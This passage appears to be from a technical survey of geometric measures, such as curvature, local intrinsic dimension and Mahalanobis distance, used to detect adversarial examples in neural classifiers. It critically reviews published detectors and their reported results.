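
Low curvature didn't always accompany good performance, however. Networks that started from large random weights had mostly flat representations, with small peaks in random places, and they failed on a part of the torus left out of training. Networks that started from small weights had high peaks at the class centres and classified that part correctly.

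Brandon and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment uses tiny networks on hand-made surfaces. Its noise is also random and stays on the data manifold. They didn't measure adversarial robustness, so the fall in curvature can't yet be linked to attacks.

### Straight and curved paths

A video gives a network a sequence of inputs, and their representations x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on form a path. Its path curvature at frame t is the angle between successive steps:

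vₜ = xₜ − xₜ₋₁

cₜ = arccos( vₜ·vₜ₊₁ / (|vₜ||vₜ₊₁|) )

For the three points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the steps are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the path curvature is 90°. If the third point is (3, 0) instead, the path is straight and its curvature is 0°, even though the second step is twice as long as the first.

This angle isn't divided by the distance travelled, so it depends on the frame rate. A path around a circle turns by 30° per step if it has 12 evenly spaced frames and by 15° if it has 24. The angle also depends strongly on noise. If independent noise in a high-dimensional layer is much larger than the real movement, each step partly undoes the one before, and the average angle approaches 120°.

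In *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (ICLR 2023), Harrington, DuTell and colleagues measured path curvature in a wide range of vision networks. They started from a 2019 finding by Hénaff and colleagues that natural videos follow straighter paths in human perception than in pixel space. The preprint's date of October 2026 is misleading, since the study was presented in 2023 and followed a 2022 workshop version, *Exploring the Perceptual Straightness of Adversarially Robust and Biologically-Inspired Visual Representations*.

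Image classifiers with ordinary training made the paths more curved than they were in the pixels. Every adversarially trained classifier had straighter paths than its ordinary counterpart, and in most of them the paths were also straighter than in the pixels. On unfamiliar videos, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had straighter paths than an ordinary one, and its probability for the correct label varied less from frame to frame.

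Among ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, those that straightened more were also more accurate under one of AutoAttack's gradient attacks. The plotted networks differ mainly in their adversarial training budget (0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0 in the ℓ2 norm), so a larger budget could have produced both the straightening and the robustness.

Other results in the study suggest that straightness and robustness can come apart:

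- Adversarial training straightened segmentation networks, which label every pixel, only slightly, and their paths stayed more curved than the input.
- Networks designed to withstand blur, noise or small shifts in an image didn't straighten videos the way adversarially trained ones did.
- VOneNet, whose first stage imitates the visual cortex, reportedly resists white-box attacks better than standard networks, yet its later layers had very curved paths. The increase began where the model adds random noise, and switching the noise off reduced it without removing it.

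Harrington and colleagues conclude that adversarial training, not robustness itself, produces straight paths. This may be because ordinary networks amplify small differences between frames, which then act like noise, while adversarial training suppresses them. Niu, Savin and Simoncelli, in *Learning predictable and robust neural representations by straightening image sequences*, took the reverse approach and made straightening the training objective. Neither approach directly provides a detector for single images, because one image has no path through a layer.

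### Curvature of graphs and of hyperbolic space

Ricci curvature describes whether nearby shortest paths in a space converge or spread apart. Ollivier-Ricci curvature extends the idea to graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. For an edge between nodes u and v it is

κ(u, v) = 1 − W / d(u, v)

Here d is the length of the shortest path from u to v. W is the average distance that weight has to travel to turn an even spread over u's neighbours into an even spread over v's. In a triangle whose edges have length 1, W and the curvature are both ½ for each edge. Negative curvature marks bottlenecks, such as a single edge connecting two of these triangles, where W is 5/3 and the curvature is −⅔.

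In *Analyzing Neural Network Robustness Using Graph Curvature*, Tan, Sia and colleagues expected networks to be more vulnerable on inputs whose signal passes through many bottlenecks. For each input, they built a graph of the active units, with shorter edges for larger weights, and computed a score that increases with the number and strength of negatively curved edges. In a small MNIST network, the average score was 1.48 for digits that withstood PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 and 1.28 for those that withstood it at 0.1.

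They report the same trend in all their networks, but it is very weak in some. Between the same two budgets, the score went from 1.15 to 1.14 in an adversarially trained version and from 3.43 to 3.44 in a convolutional network. The score is also unreliable for comparing networks. In a deeper network, adversarial training raised accuracy at 0.1 from 0.7% to 69.2%, while the score at 0.03 rose slightly, from 2.04 to 2.10.

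The designer of a hyperbolic network chooses its curvature. Hyperbolic space has the same negative curvature, −c, everywhere. Its volume grows exponentially with distance, which suits data with a tree-like hierarchy. The Poincaré ball represents this space as the inside of a ball of radius 1/√c, whose edge is infinitely far from the centre.

*Curvature Under Attack in hZACH-ViT* (Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero, 2026) compared a Poincaré final layer with flat and spherical ones in a small vision transformer, using three medical image collections. With c = 1, the Poincaré version had the lowest attack success rate on every collection and at every budget, but it was also the worst at classifying clean images.

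Retraining with c = 0.1 improved clean performance in all 15 paired runs but removed the largest gain in robustness. On OrganAMNIST, a collection of organ scans, the success rate of a strong attack at 4/255 rose from 89.7% to 99.3%. In exact arithmetic, rescaling the features and logits can offset any change in c, so the value of c is meaningful only relative to their scale.

Computers also have to keep points slightly inside the edge of the ball. With c = 1, between 40% and 47% of clean images reached this limit, where changing a feature's length has almost no effect. With c = 0.1, no clean images reached it. The spherical version, for which the rescaling is exact even in practice, changed by at most 1.5 percentage points under the same attack.

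Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero trained the two versions separately, so they don't claim that the numerical limit alone caused the apparent robustness. When they attached the final layers to a fixed network instead, the Poincaré version was no longer the hardest to attack. The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that negative curvature generally protects against attacks.

### What bends in each case

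The table compares the quantities called curvature, including the Fisher eigenvalues. Most depend on both the network and the input, but few have been used as detection scores.

| Quantity | What bends | What it belongs to | Measured link to adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary curvature | The decision boundary | The network; its sign depends on the input's side | Negative on average near clean images; its sign reveals many minimal attacks. Paiton and colleagues found flatter boundaries after adversarial training |
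| Inverse radius of the largest ball touching the boundary | The boundary at its sharpest bend | The network | A condition in a theorem on random noise; not measured |
| Loss curvature | The graph of the loss over input space | The input and the network | Lower after adversarial training; penalising it improves robustness; AUC of 86.0% in a detector that also uses hidden layers |
| Fisher eigenvalues | The KL divergence as a function of the perturbation; as a metric, nothing | The input and the network | Larger where a smaller perturbation suffices; AUC of 80% to 99% in Zhao and colleagues |
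| Bending of Fisher leaves | Surfaces of constant output | The network, at each input | Recomputing the direction makes attacks somewhat more effective, according to Tron and colleagues |
| Intrinsic curvature of a representation | The surface that a layer makes of the data manifold | The network, at each point of the manifold | None measured; random training noise lowered it in Brandon and colleagues |
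| Path curvature | A sequence of representations | The network and a sequence of inputs | Lower in adversarially trained classifiers, but not in all robust networks, in Harrington and colleagues |
| Graph Ricci curvature | Nothing literally; negative values mark bottlenecks | The input and the network | More negative for less robust digits in some networks of Tan and colleagues, with almost no trend in others |
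| Hyperbolic curvature | The space chosen for the final layer | The network's design | Lower attack success at c = 1, confounded by scale and numerical limits, in Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero |

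## Local intrinsic dimension as a detection score

Local intrinsic dimension (LID) describes how data are spread around a single point, whereas most of the curvatures in the previous section describe a network or a region of its input space. A detector can therefore compute LID for every input, using only the distances from that input to its nearest neighbours in a set of clean examples. These distances can be measured between pixels or between representations.

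### From neighbour counts to a dimension

In m-dimensional space, the volume of a ball is proportional to the m-th power of its radius. If data fill the space evenly, doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours on a line, quadruples it on a flat sheet and multiplies it by eight in a solid. The counts therefore reveal the dimension. If N₁ points lie within distance r₁ and N₂ within distance r₂, then

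m = ln(N₂/N₁) / ln(r₂/r₁)

LID applies this formula to two radii that are almost equal. Let F(r) be the probability that a random data point lies within distance r of x. In Michael Houle's definition,

LID(r) = r·F′(r) / F(r)

and the LID of x is the limit of this as r goes to zero. If F(r) is proportional to rᵐ, the formula gives m at every radius. For real data the result is rarely a whole number.

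Nobody knows F for real data, so researchers estimate LID from the distances r₁ to r_k between x and its k nearest neighbours. The usual choice is the maximum-likelihood estimator:

estimate = −1 / [ (1/k) Σᵢ ln(rᵢ/r_k) ]

With three neighbours at distances 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, the logarithms are −0.693, −0.223 and 0. Their average is −0.305, and the estimated local intrinsic dimension is the negative reciprocal of this, about 3.3. With neighbours at 0.9, 0.95 and 1.0, the average is −0.052 and the estimate is about 19. In many dimensions, the nearest neighbours tend to be almost equally far away because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface.

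But a point's neighbours are also almost equally far away when the point is far from all the data. Suppose x lies on a flat two-dimensional sheet, with neighbours at distances 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. If x moves 3 units straight off the sheet, those distances become 3.04, 3.10 and 3.16, and the estimate jumps from 3.3 to 52, even though the sheet is still two-dimensional. A move of 1 unit raises the estimate to 9.0, and a move of 0.1 leaves it close to 3.3.

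There is an exact version of this for data that evenly fill a flat manifold of dimension m. Take a point at height h above the manifold and a ball around it that reaches out to a distance s along the manifold. At that radius,

LID(r) = m(1 + h²/s²)

The score thus depends on the point's height h relative to the width of the neighbourhood. No data lie within distance h of such a point, so the limit at r = 0 doesn't exist and a detector has to use estimates at a finite radius.

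Unlike measures of density, the LID estimate stays the same when all the distances are multiplied by ten. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with one normal point and one adversarial point. Each has 50 neighbours at the same average distance, and their estimated densities are the same, but the estimated LID is 1.5 for the normal point and 4.4 for the adversarial one.

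### Why an attack might raise the score

Ma and colleagues start from the off-manifold argument and add that the altered image enters an adversarial region with many more dimensions. They also expect the image's nearest clean neighbours to come from several manifolds, which together span more dimensions than any one does alone.

The dimension of the adversarial region can't affect the estimate directly, because the detector measures distances only to clean examples. The simpler explanation, that the score rises because adversarial examples lie off the manifold, fails in pixel space because the distances are too small. Two CIFAR-10 images whose colour values typically differ by 0.1 are 5.5 apart in the ℓ2 norm, while the Carlini-Wagner perturbations in this study averaged 0.37 in length. With h = 0.37 and s = 5.5, the score rises by less than half a percent.

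Any useful difference must therefore arise inside the network, where later layers can amplify a small change. This is consistent with measurements on CIFAR-10, where the scores of clean and adversarial images became distinguishable only in the fully connected layers near the end of the network and differed most in the final softmax layer.

### The detector of Ma and colleagues

Training the detector takes four steps:

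1. Take a minibatch of 100 clean images that the network classifies correctly.
2. Make an adversarial copy of each image, and a noisy copy with random noise of the same size.
3. Run all three sets through the network. At each layer, find every image's k nearest neighbours within the clean minibatch and estimate its LID from their distances.
4. Train a logistic regression, which combines the layers' scores in a weighted sum, to separate the adversarial copies from the clean and noisy images.

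The detector compares a new input with a minibatch of clean training images in the same way. It learns from the noisy copies not to flag harmless noise.

Ma and colleagues tested it on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They chose k = 20 for the first two and k = 30 for SVHN. The table compares the AUC, in percent, with that of a detector that combines kernel density and Bayesian uncertainty.

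| Attack | MNIST, LID | MNIST, earlier scores | CIFAR-10, LID | CIFAR-10, earlier scores | SVHN, LID | SVHN, earlier scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 96.9 | 82.4 | 82.4 | 70.4 | 97.6 | 86.9 |
| Iterated steps, stopping at the first error | 99.6 | 99.2 | 82.5 | 81.3 | 87.6 | 83.6 |
| Iterated steps, 50 in all | 99.8 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 98.9 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| Changes to a few pixels (JSMA) | 92.2 | 90.1 | 95.9 | 88.9 | 95.1 | 93.2 |
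| Carlini-Wagner | 99.2 | 95.4 | 98.9 | 93.8 | 97.6 | 90.7 |

LID did better in all 15 comparisons, though in several the difference was about one percentage point or less. Larger perturbations weren't always easier to detect. On CIFAR-10, the single gradient step had an average ℓ2 length of 2.74, more than seven times that of the Carlini-Wagner attack, yet the AUC for detecting it was 16 points lower.

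A detector trained only on the single-step attack also detected the other attacks. On CIFAR-10, its AUC was 82.3% for the iterated attack that stops early (82.5% when trained on that attack), 91.6% for the 50-step attack (99.8%), 89.9% for JSMA (95.9%) and 93.3% for Carlini-Wagner (98.9%). Ma and colleagues took this as a sign that different attacks reach regions with similar dimensional properties. However, they ran every attack at its default settings and tested transfer from only one attack.

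### Confidence and examples made on another model

The default Carlini-Wagner attack uses a confidence margin of κ = 0, so it stops where the two highest logits are almost tied. This may explain much of LID's high AUC on this attack. At a tie, the softmax layer gives each of the two classes a probability of about ½. A clean image confidently classified as either class has a probability near 1 for that class, so its softmax output is about 0.71 away from the adversarial example's. If all ten classes are equally common, a minibatch of 100 contains 20 images from the two tied classes. These are the adversarial example's 20 nearest neighbours, and because they are all at almost the same distance, its estimated LID is very high.

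With κ = 10, the wrong class has a probability above 99.9%, and the adversarial example lies among the clean images of that class, so its score at the softmax layer should be ordinary. But this explanation doesn't cover every attack. The 50-step attack also goes well past the boundary, yet its detection AUC was above 99% on all three data sets.

Athalye and colleagues had shown that high-confidence adversarial examples can evade the detector. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) asked whether training the detector on such examples would fix this. They attacked 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, using the networks of Ma and colleagues. The table shows the results, in percent, for the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10. Detectors trained at the same κ as the test come first, followed by a detector trained on all five κ values.

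| κ | AUC, same κ in training | Detected, same κ in training | AUC, all κ in training | Detected, all κ in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1 | 89.2 | 84.2 | 44.6 |
| 10 | 93.9 | 65.4 | 83.2 | 43.1 |
| 20 | 83.2 | 43.2 | 82.2 | 42.7 |
| 30 | 82.9 | 43.3 | 82.0 | 43.7 |
| 40 | 82.9 | 40.4 | 82.1 | 41.7 |

Even a detector trained on exactly the attack it faced missed more than half of the examples once κ reached 20. On MNIST, the AUC fell from 89.2% at κ = 0 to 77.8% at κ = 30. The AUC at κ = 0 is ten points below the 99.2% that Ma and colleagues reported for the same attack, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

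Lu and colleagues were surprised that training on a mixture of confidence levels removed the detector's advantage at κ = 0. The likely reason is that logistic regression gives each layer one fixed weight. If low-confidence examples score high at a layer and high-confidence examples don't, no single weight suits both. A more flexible classifier might work better, but Lu and colleagues didn't test one.

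The elastic-net attack, which also penalises the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes), was harder to detect even at κ = 0. On CIFAR-10, the detector detected 43% or 65% of the attack's examples, depending on the rule for choosing the final perturbation.

Lu and colleagues also tested transfer attacks, with examples made on a different network. On CIFAR-10, the detector flagged only 1% of the Carlini-Wagner examples at κ = 0 and 18% at κ = 40. These rates understate the detector's performance because the defended network still classified 96% and 84% of the examples correctly. Their results imply that the detector caught about 38% of the examples that did fool the network at κ = 40, close to the 40% it caught when the examples were made on the defended network itself. On MNIST, the corresponding figures are 35% and 49%. High confidence, which helps examples transfer, seems to affect detection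 more than the transfer itself does.

### Intrinsic dimension and vulnerability

The LID of a clean input may also affect how easy it is to attack. Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2016), in *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, a technical report whose final version appeared in 2017, proved this for nearest-neighbour classifiers. The attacker picks a target point z, the k-th nearest neighbour of x, and moves x straight towards it by a fraction δ of the distance. In a large enough data set, z is then expected to be the nearest neighbour if δ is slightly more than

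1 − (2k)^(−2/LID)

For k = 100, the attacker has to cover 41% of the distance at an LID of 20, but only 10% at an LID of 100. The theorem assumes that LID varies continuously around x, that δ is below ½, and that the number of data points tends to infinity.

The experiments showed the same trend. With a billion image descriptors of low to moderate LID, only 22 of 10,000 test points had to move farther than the formula predicts. For network features from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the required fraction also fell as LID rose, but more slowly than predicted, because these data sets are too small for the limit to apply. Amsaleg and colleagues only conjecture that the result extends to deep networks. According to *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval* (2020), which studies the same effect in search systems, the required fraction also varies less from case to case as LID grows.

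This theory concerns the LID of the clean input, so it gives no reason to expect a higher score after an attack. It also suggests that the clean inputs with the highest LID should be the easiest to attack, and these are the clean inputs a detector is most likely to flag by mistake.

Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2021), in *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations*, studied the perturbed point directly. They considered a clean point a, its perturbed version b, and a clean reference point c. Let x be the distance from a to c, y the distance from b to c, and δx the length of the perturbation. They proved upper and lower bounds on the LID of b, both close to

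ln( F_b(y) / F_b(δx) ) / ln( y / δx )

where F_b(r) is the probability that a data point lies within distance r of b. This is the formula for two radii again. They conclude that LID rises with δ, but the bounds alone don't imply it. If the data around b evenly fill an m-dimensional space, the expression equals m for every δ. The proof also assumes a large sample and a smooth distribution with data arbitrarily close to b, which excludes a point strictly off the manifold.

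Weerasinghe and colleagues moved 50 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 in the direction of the loss gradient and found that the estimated LID and both bounds increased with δ. However, the perturbations were up to 2.5 times as long as the distance to the reference point, far beyond what most attacks use. The bounds become numerically unstable as δ approaches zero. The researchers consider such small values unlikely in practice, but the Carlini-Wagner perturbations on CIFAR-10 correspond to a δ of about 0.07 if the reference image is 5.5 away.

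### What the estimate depends on

Using more neighbours, k, reduces the random error of the maximum-likelihood estimate. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations* (2025) gives the estimate's variance as about d²/(k − 3), where d is the true dimension. The typical random error is therefore about 24% of the true value with k = 20 and 10% with k = 100. But a larger neighbourhood includes more of the manifold's curvature and uneven density, so the bias of this kind of estimator should grow with k, according to *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025).

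*Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) measured how the number of neighbours, k, and the sample size affect other estimators based on neighbour distances. With 2,500 points, raising k from 5 to 20 increased the average error from 6.0% to 8.1% for MiND and from 7.4% to 16.8% for Gride. With k fixed at 10, increasing the sample from 625 to 5,000 points cut MiND's error from 14.1% to 5.4%.

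Ma and colleagues used far fewer points, taking 20 neighbours from a minibatch of 100. Such a neighbourhood covers a fifth of the minibatch and usually includes images of other classes, so the estimate is hardly a local dimension. They acknowledge that the estimator is unstable with so few points but argue that training the detector compensates for this. A detector needs only a consistent difference between clean and adversarial inputs, so an error that affects both equally does no harm.

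Minibatches of 1,000 improved the best AUC further, but larger samples bring the neighbours closer only slowly. On a 20-dimensional manifold, making the sample ten times as large shrinks the radius that contains the 20 nearest neighbours by 11%.

*A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) found that even a little noise can hide the local structure, and that more data won't necessarily help. Larger neighbourhoods reduce the effect of noise but increase the error from curvature. In *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026), random noise around a ten-dimensional sphere raised the estimates of every method tested, so a high score may only mean that an input is noisy.

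### A test against ordinary noise in speech

In *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues (2026) compared attacks with ordinary noise on 918 recordings. They used two 12-layer speech models, WavLM and wav2vec 2.0, and two kinds of PGD attack, one that distorts the final representation and one that distorts the transcription. The ordinary noise was random (Gaussian) noise, the babble of a crowd or a second speaker. They matched attacks and noise by signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB). At 0 dB the perturbation is as strong as the speech, and at 40 dB it has a hundredth of the speech's amplitude.

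The table shows how much the average LID rose in WavLM for two values of k.

| Perturbation | 0 dB, k = 50 | 0 dB, k = 100 | 40 dB, k = 50 | 40 dB, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on the representation | 12.40 | 12.46 | 2.24 | 2.10 |
| PGD on the transcription | 11.30 | 11.46 | 1.99 | 1.84 |
| Second speaker | 4.85 | 5.52 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Babble | 2.99 | 4.48 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.51 | 2.35 | 0.79 | 0.60 |

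Both attacks and ordinary noise raised LID, but attacks raised it more for every k used. The comparison with Gaussian noise is unfair at 0 dB, because the noise had a fixed amplitude that kept it well below the permitted strength.

These scores also differ from those of Ma and colleagues because Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues looked for each sound frame's neighbours among frames with the same kind of perturbation, not among clean ones. The rise is therefore better evidence that attacks spread representations over more dimensions, since distance from clean data can't directly explain it. However, a detector that receives one suspicious recording has no such collection of attacked frames to compare it with.

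The early layers separated attacks from noise best, but in the CIFAR-10 network the last layer did. The best layer evidently depends on the model, and perhaps on the type of data, so the weights of a detector built for one network can't simply be reused in another.

For each attack and noise level, they trained a logistic regression detector on 12 scores per recording, one from each layer. The detectors separated attacks from ordinary noise almost perfectly at 0 dB. At 40 dB, the AUC ranged from 78% to 98%, and detectors set to catch 95% of attacks also flagged between 11% and 69% of the noisy recordings. However, at most 3% of these attacks damaged the transcription seriously enough to meet the study's criterion.

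Some stronger attacks were both harmful and easy to detect. At 20 dB, the attack on WavLM's representation damaged 73% of transcriptions, and the detection AUC rounded to 100%. The study also reports that a different attack is easier to detect on each of the two models, but this may be a labelling error. For wav2vec 2.0, the attack listed with a 2% success rate at 20 dB raised the word error rate by 51 percentage points according to another table, while the one listed at 78% raised it by only 5.

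### Other uses of the score

*Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection via Curvature and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) applies LID to adversarial prompts, and *GeoDetect* (2026) applies it to models that combine images with text. *GradID* (2025) instead measures the intrinsic dimension of a network's gradients and is based on the opposite hypothesis, that natural inputs have a higher dimension than adversarial ones. Whether an attack should raise or lower the score therefore depends on which vectors the detector compares.

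## Distance and density in representation space as detection scores

LID ignores the overall scale of distances, so it doesn't directly measure how far an input is from clean data, which is the simplest sign that the input is unusual. Other detectors take an input's representation z at some layer and measure how far it is from the representations of clean images, or how densely those representations surround it.

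### Three scores

The k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) distance is the average distance from z to its k nearest clean representations. The point on a flat sheet in the previous section had neighbours at distances 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, so its k-NN distance is 0.77. Moving it 3 units off the sheet raises this to 3.10.

A kernel density estimate uses all n clean points but gives nearby ones far more weight:

density(z) = (1/n) Σᵢ exp(−|z − zᵢ|² / σ²)

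The bandwidth σ determines what counts as nearby. With σ = 1, a clean point at distance 1 adds 0.37 to the sum and one at distance 3 adds 0.0001. If σ is too small, the estimate has a spike at each clean point and gaps in between, and if it is too large, separate clusters blur together. A detector flags inputs with low density.

The Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the mean μ of the clean representations, scaled by how much they vary in each direction:

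M(z) = √( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) )

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the clean points. Suppose their mean is at the origin and their coordinates are uncorrelated, with a standard deviation of 3 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second. The point (3, 0) has a Euclidean distance of 3 from the mean but a Mahalanobis distance of 1. The point (0, 1.5) has a Euclidean distance of 1.5 but a Mahalanobis distance of 3. The Mahalanobis distance is therefore better than the Euclidean distance at detecting a short movement in a direction in which clean images vary little.

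Rescaling a ReLU unit, as in the first section, also leaves all Mahalanobis distances unchanged, because the covariance changes along with the unit. The same rescaling can change the k-NN distance and the kernel density.

The Mahalanobis distance treats the whole cloud of clean points as a single ellipsoid. The mean always gets the lowest score, zero, even if no clean points are near it. If the clean points are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, each has a Mahalanobis distance of √2, so the empty centre looks more normal than any of them. The k-NN distance would flag the centre, because its nearest neighbours are 1 away.

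### Detectors from 2017 and 2018

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, based a detector on the off-manifold argument. They estimated how densely training images of the predicted class surround an input in the last hidden layer, where they expected each class to have a simpler shape than in pixel space. When they attacked several MNIST digits step by step, the density fell for the true class and rose for the wrong one. The two densities usually crossed near the step where the predicted label changed.

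Density can't detect an adversarial example that ends up very close to the wrong class, so a second score measures the network's uncertainty. Each input goes through the network 50 times with dropout, which switches off random units, and the uncertainty is how much the outputs vary. On CIFAR-10, an iterated attack that stopped at the first error raised the uncertainty for 83.4% of images and lowered the density for 76.4%. When the attack continued well past the decision boundary, the uncertainty rose for only 4.0% of images, but the density fell for 98.8%.

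Feinman and colleagues combined the two scores with a logistic regression. Zhao and colleagues and Ma and colleagues compared their own detectors with these "earlier scores". For all attacks combined, the AUC was 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on SVHN. The detector had to separate adversarial images from both clean images and images with a similar amount of random noise, but it was trained and tested on the same attacks. The results also seem to depend on the implementation. For the iterated attack that continues past the boundary, Feinman and colleagues report an AUC of 82.1% on MNIST, while Ma and colleagues measured 98.8% with the same pair of scores.

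On CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner attack lowered the density for 92.4% of images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) found that most of the closest adversarial examples had a higher density than the original images. The size of the perturbations may explain the difference. Feinman and colleagues used a version of the attack that changes few pixels by large amounts. Its perturbations had an average ℓ2 length of 2.70, about seven times that of the Carlini-Wagner perturbations in the study by Ma and colleagues.

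Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, used neighbours' labels rather than their distances. Their method finds the nearest training images at every layer and counts how many have a label that differs from the network's prediction. Suppose it uses ten neighbours in each of three layers, and the network classifies an altered image of a panda as a bus. If the neighbours are all pandas in the first two layers and all buses in the last, 20 of the 30 labels differ from the prediction. The method compares this count with the counts for held-out clean images. If only 2% of the clean images have at least 20 mismatches, the prediction's credibility is 2%.

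Credibility was below 10% on transformed images, including rotated ones, and on images from classes missing from the training data, while an ordinary network's confidence was between 20% and 50%. Papernot and McDaniel also report low credibility for adversarial examples. But credibility depends only on the labels of the nearest neighbours, so an input far from all the training data can still have high credibility if those labels agree.

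In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee and colleagues (2018) scored inputs by their Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, using one covariance matrix for all classes. This reduces the problem of the empty centre, since a point midway between several clusters is far from every class mean.

Their justification is that if the representations of each class are normally distributed with a shared covariance, the class probabilities are exactly a softmax of linear scores, as in a network's last layer. The reverse doesn't follow, because a softmax layer can work with representations of any shape. They claim only that the representations might be normally distributed, and in support they found that assigning each image to the nearest class mean was about as accurate as using the softmax.

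The full detector adds two steps to the basic score. It first changes the input slightly in the direction that lowers its Mahalanobis distance, which affects clean and abnormal inputs differently. It then combines the scores from all layers in a logistic regression. At a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the basic score detected 54.5% of SVHN images, and the full detector detected 96.4%. At the same threshold, the full detector caught 95.8% of Carlini-Wagner examples on CIFAR-10, compared with 82.9% for LID. For DeepFool examples, earlier layers often gave better scores than the last one.

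How well the method works also depends on the network that supplies the representations. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz tested variants of it on many pretrained vision models for detecting inputs from outside the training distribution. Performance varied widely and could change substantially with the pretraining data and with fine-tuning.

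### GeoDetect and vision-language models

CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, has one encoder for images and one for text. Training gives an image and its caption similar embeddings, which are representations in a shared space. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing its embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picking the most similar. CLIP is called an aligned model because it keeps the two kinds of embedding separate. Fused models such as ALBEF and TCL have an additional encoder that combines them.

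*GeoDetect* applies k-NN distance, kernel density, Mahalanobis distance and LID to these models. The first three scores use only the image encoder's output. LID uses several layers and, in fused models, also the combined embedding. The detector compares each input with a random batch of clean images, 128 for CLIP and 64 for the fused models. It sets k to 10 for k-NN distance. For LID, it sets k to 100 for CLIP and 40 for the fused models, which are even larger shares of the batch than Ma and colleagues used.

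The researchers used three kinds of attack, all with ten steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for the image. One targets the image embedding, another the fused embedding, and the third, Co-Attack, changes the image and one text token (a word or part of a word) together. The attacks are designed to move the embedding away from its original position, which favours the detector when it measures distance in the same embedding that the attack targets.

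They mixed the adversarial examples with clean ones, used 80% of the mixture for calibration and tested on the other 20%. Every detector is therefore calibrated on the same attack it is tested on. For the three distance and density scores, calibration only sets the threshold, which has no effect on the AUC. For LID, it also fits the weights of a logistic regression. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that needs neither adversarial examples nor access to the classifier it protects.

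*GeoDetect* claims to be the first theoretically grounded detection framework for vision-language models that isn't tied to one task. *Topological Signatures of Adversaries in Multimodal Alignments* (2025) had already tested detection of six attacks on five versions of CLIP and three of BLIP, another vision-language model. It used a two-sample test, which compares whole collections of embeddings.

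### Evidence for movement off the manifold

The theory behind *GeoDetect* starts from anisotropy, the tendency of embeddings to vary much more in some directions than in others. One measure it uses is the effective rank, exp(H), where H is the entropy of the embedding matrix's singular values after they are divided by their sum. For two singular values, the effective rank is 2 if they are equal and 1.38 if their ratio is 9 to 1.

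The vision-language models had lower scores than a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which the researchers interpret as stronger anisotropy. But the score, exp(H) divided by the logarithm of the number of dimensions, still depends on the embedding's size. Embeddings spread evenly in every direction would score 269 in 2,048 dimensions, the usual size of ResNet-50's final representation, but only 82 in 512 dimensions, the size of CLIP ViT-B/16's embedding. Some of the difference may therefore come from the number of dimensions. ALBEF also appeared more anisotropic on two other measures, which are based on sums of exponentials along the main directions of the embeddings.

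Three measurements on the ResNet-50 version of CLIP are meant to show that attacks push embeddings off the manifold:

- Adversarial embeddings had more energy, or squared length, in the directions that clean embeddings use least.
- When the researchers reconstructed embeddings from the ten directions in which clean ones vary most, the error was larger for adversarial embeddings.
- Along individual directions, the distributions of clean and adversarial embeddings differed most in the 20 or so directions in which clean embeddings vary most.

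The first two results fit the off-manifold account. But ten directions are a very crude model of the manifold for an embedding with about a thousand dimensions, and much of what distinguishes one clean photograph from another must also lie outside them. The third result shows that attacks also change the embedding strongly in directions along which clean images vary. None of the three results includes images with random noise of the same size as the attacks, so they don't show whether the movement is specific to attacks.

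### Whether off-manifold points are farther away

The central theorem is that if a clean embedding is at most α from the manifold and an adversarial one is at least γ from it, with γ > 3α, then the adversarial embedding has a larger average distance to random clean embeddings than the clean one does.

A point off a manifold can be closer to the points on it than those points are, on average, to each other. The centre of a unit circle is 1 away from every point on the circle, while two random points on the circle are on average 4/π, or about 1.27, apart. On a unit sphere in many dimensions, two random points are about 1.41 apart, so the centre is even closer by comparison.

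The paper's theorem doesn't apply to the circle because it assumes that points follow a normal distribution and vary more in some directions than in others (anisotropy). The circle's points do neither. Anisotropy alone doesn't solve the problem. Stretching the circle into an ellipse with half-axes of 10 and 1 makes the average distance 6.5 from the centre and 8.2 between two random points, which is the same ratio as before.

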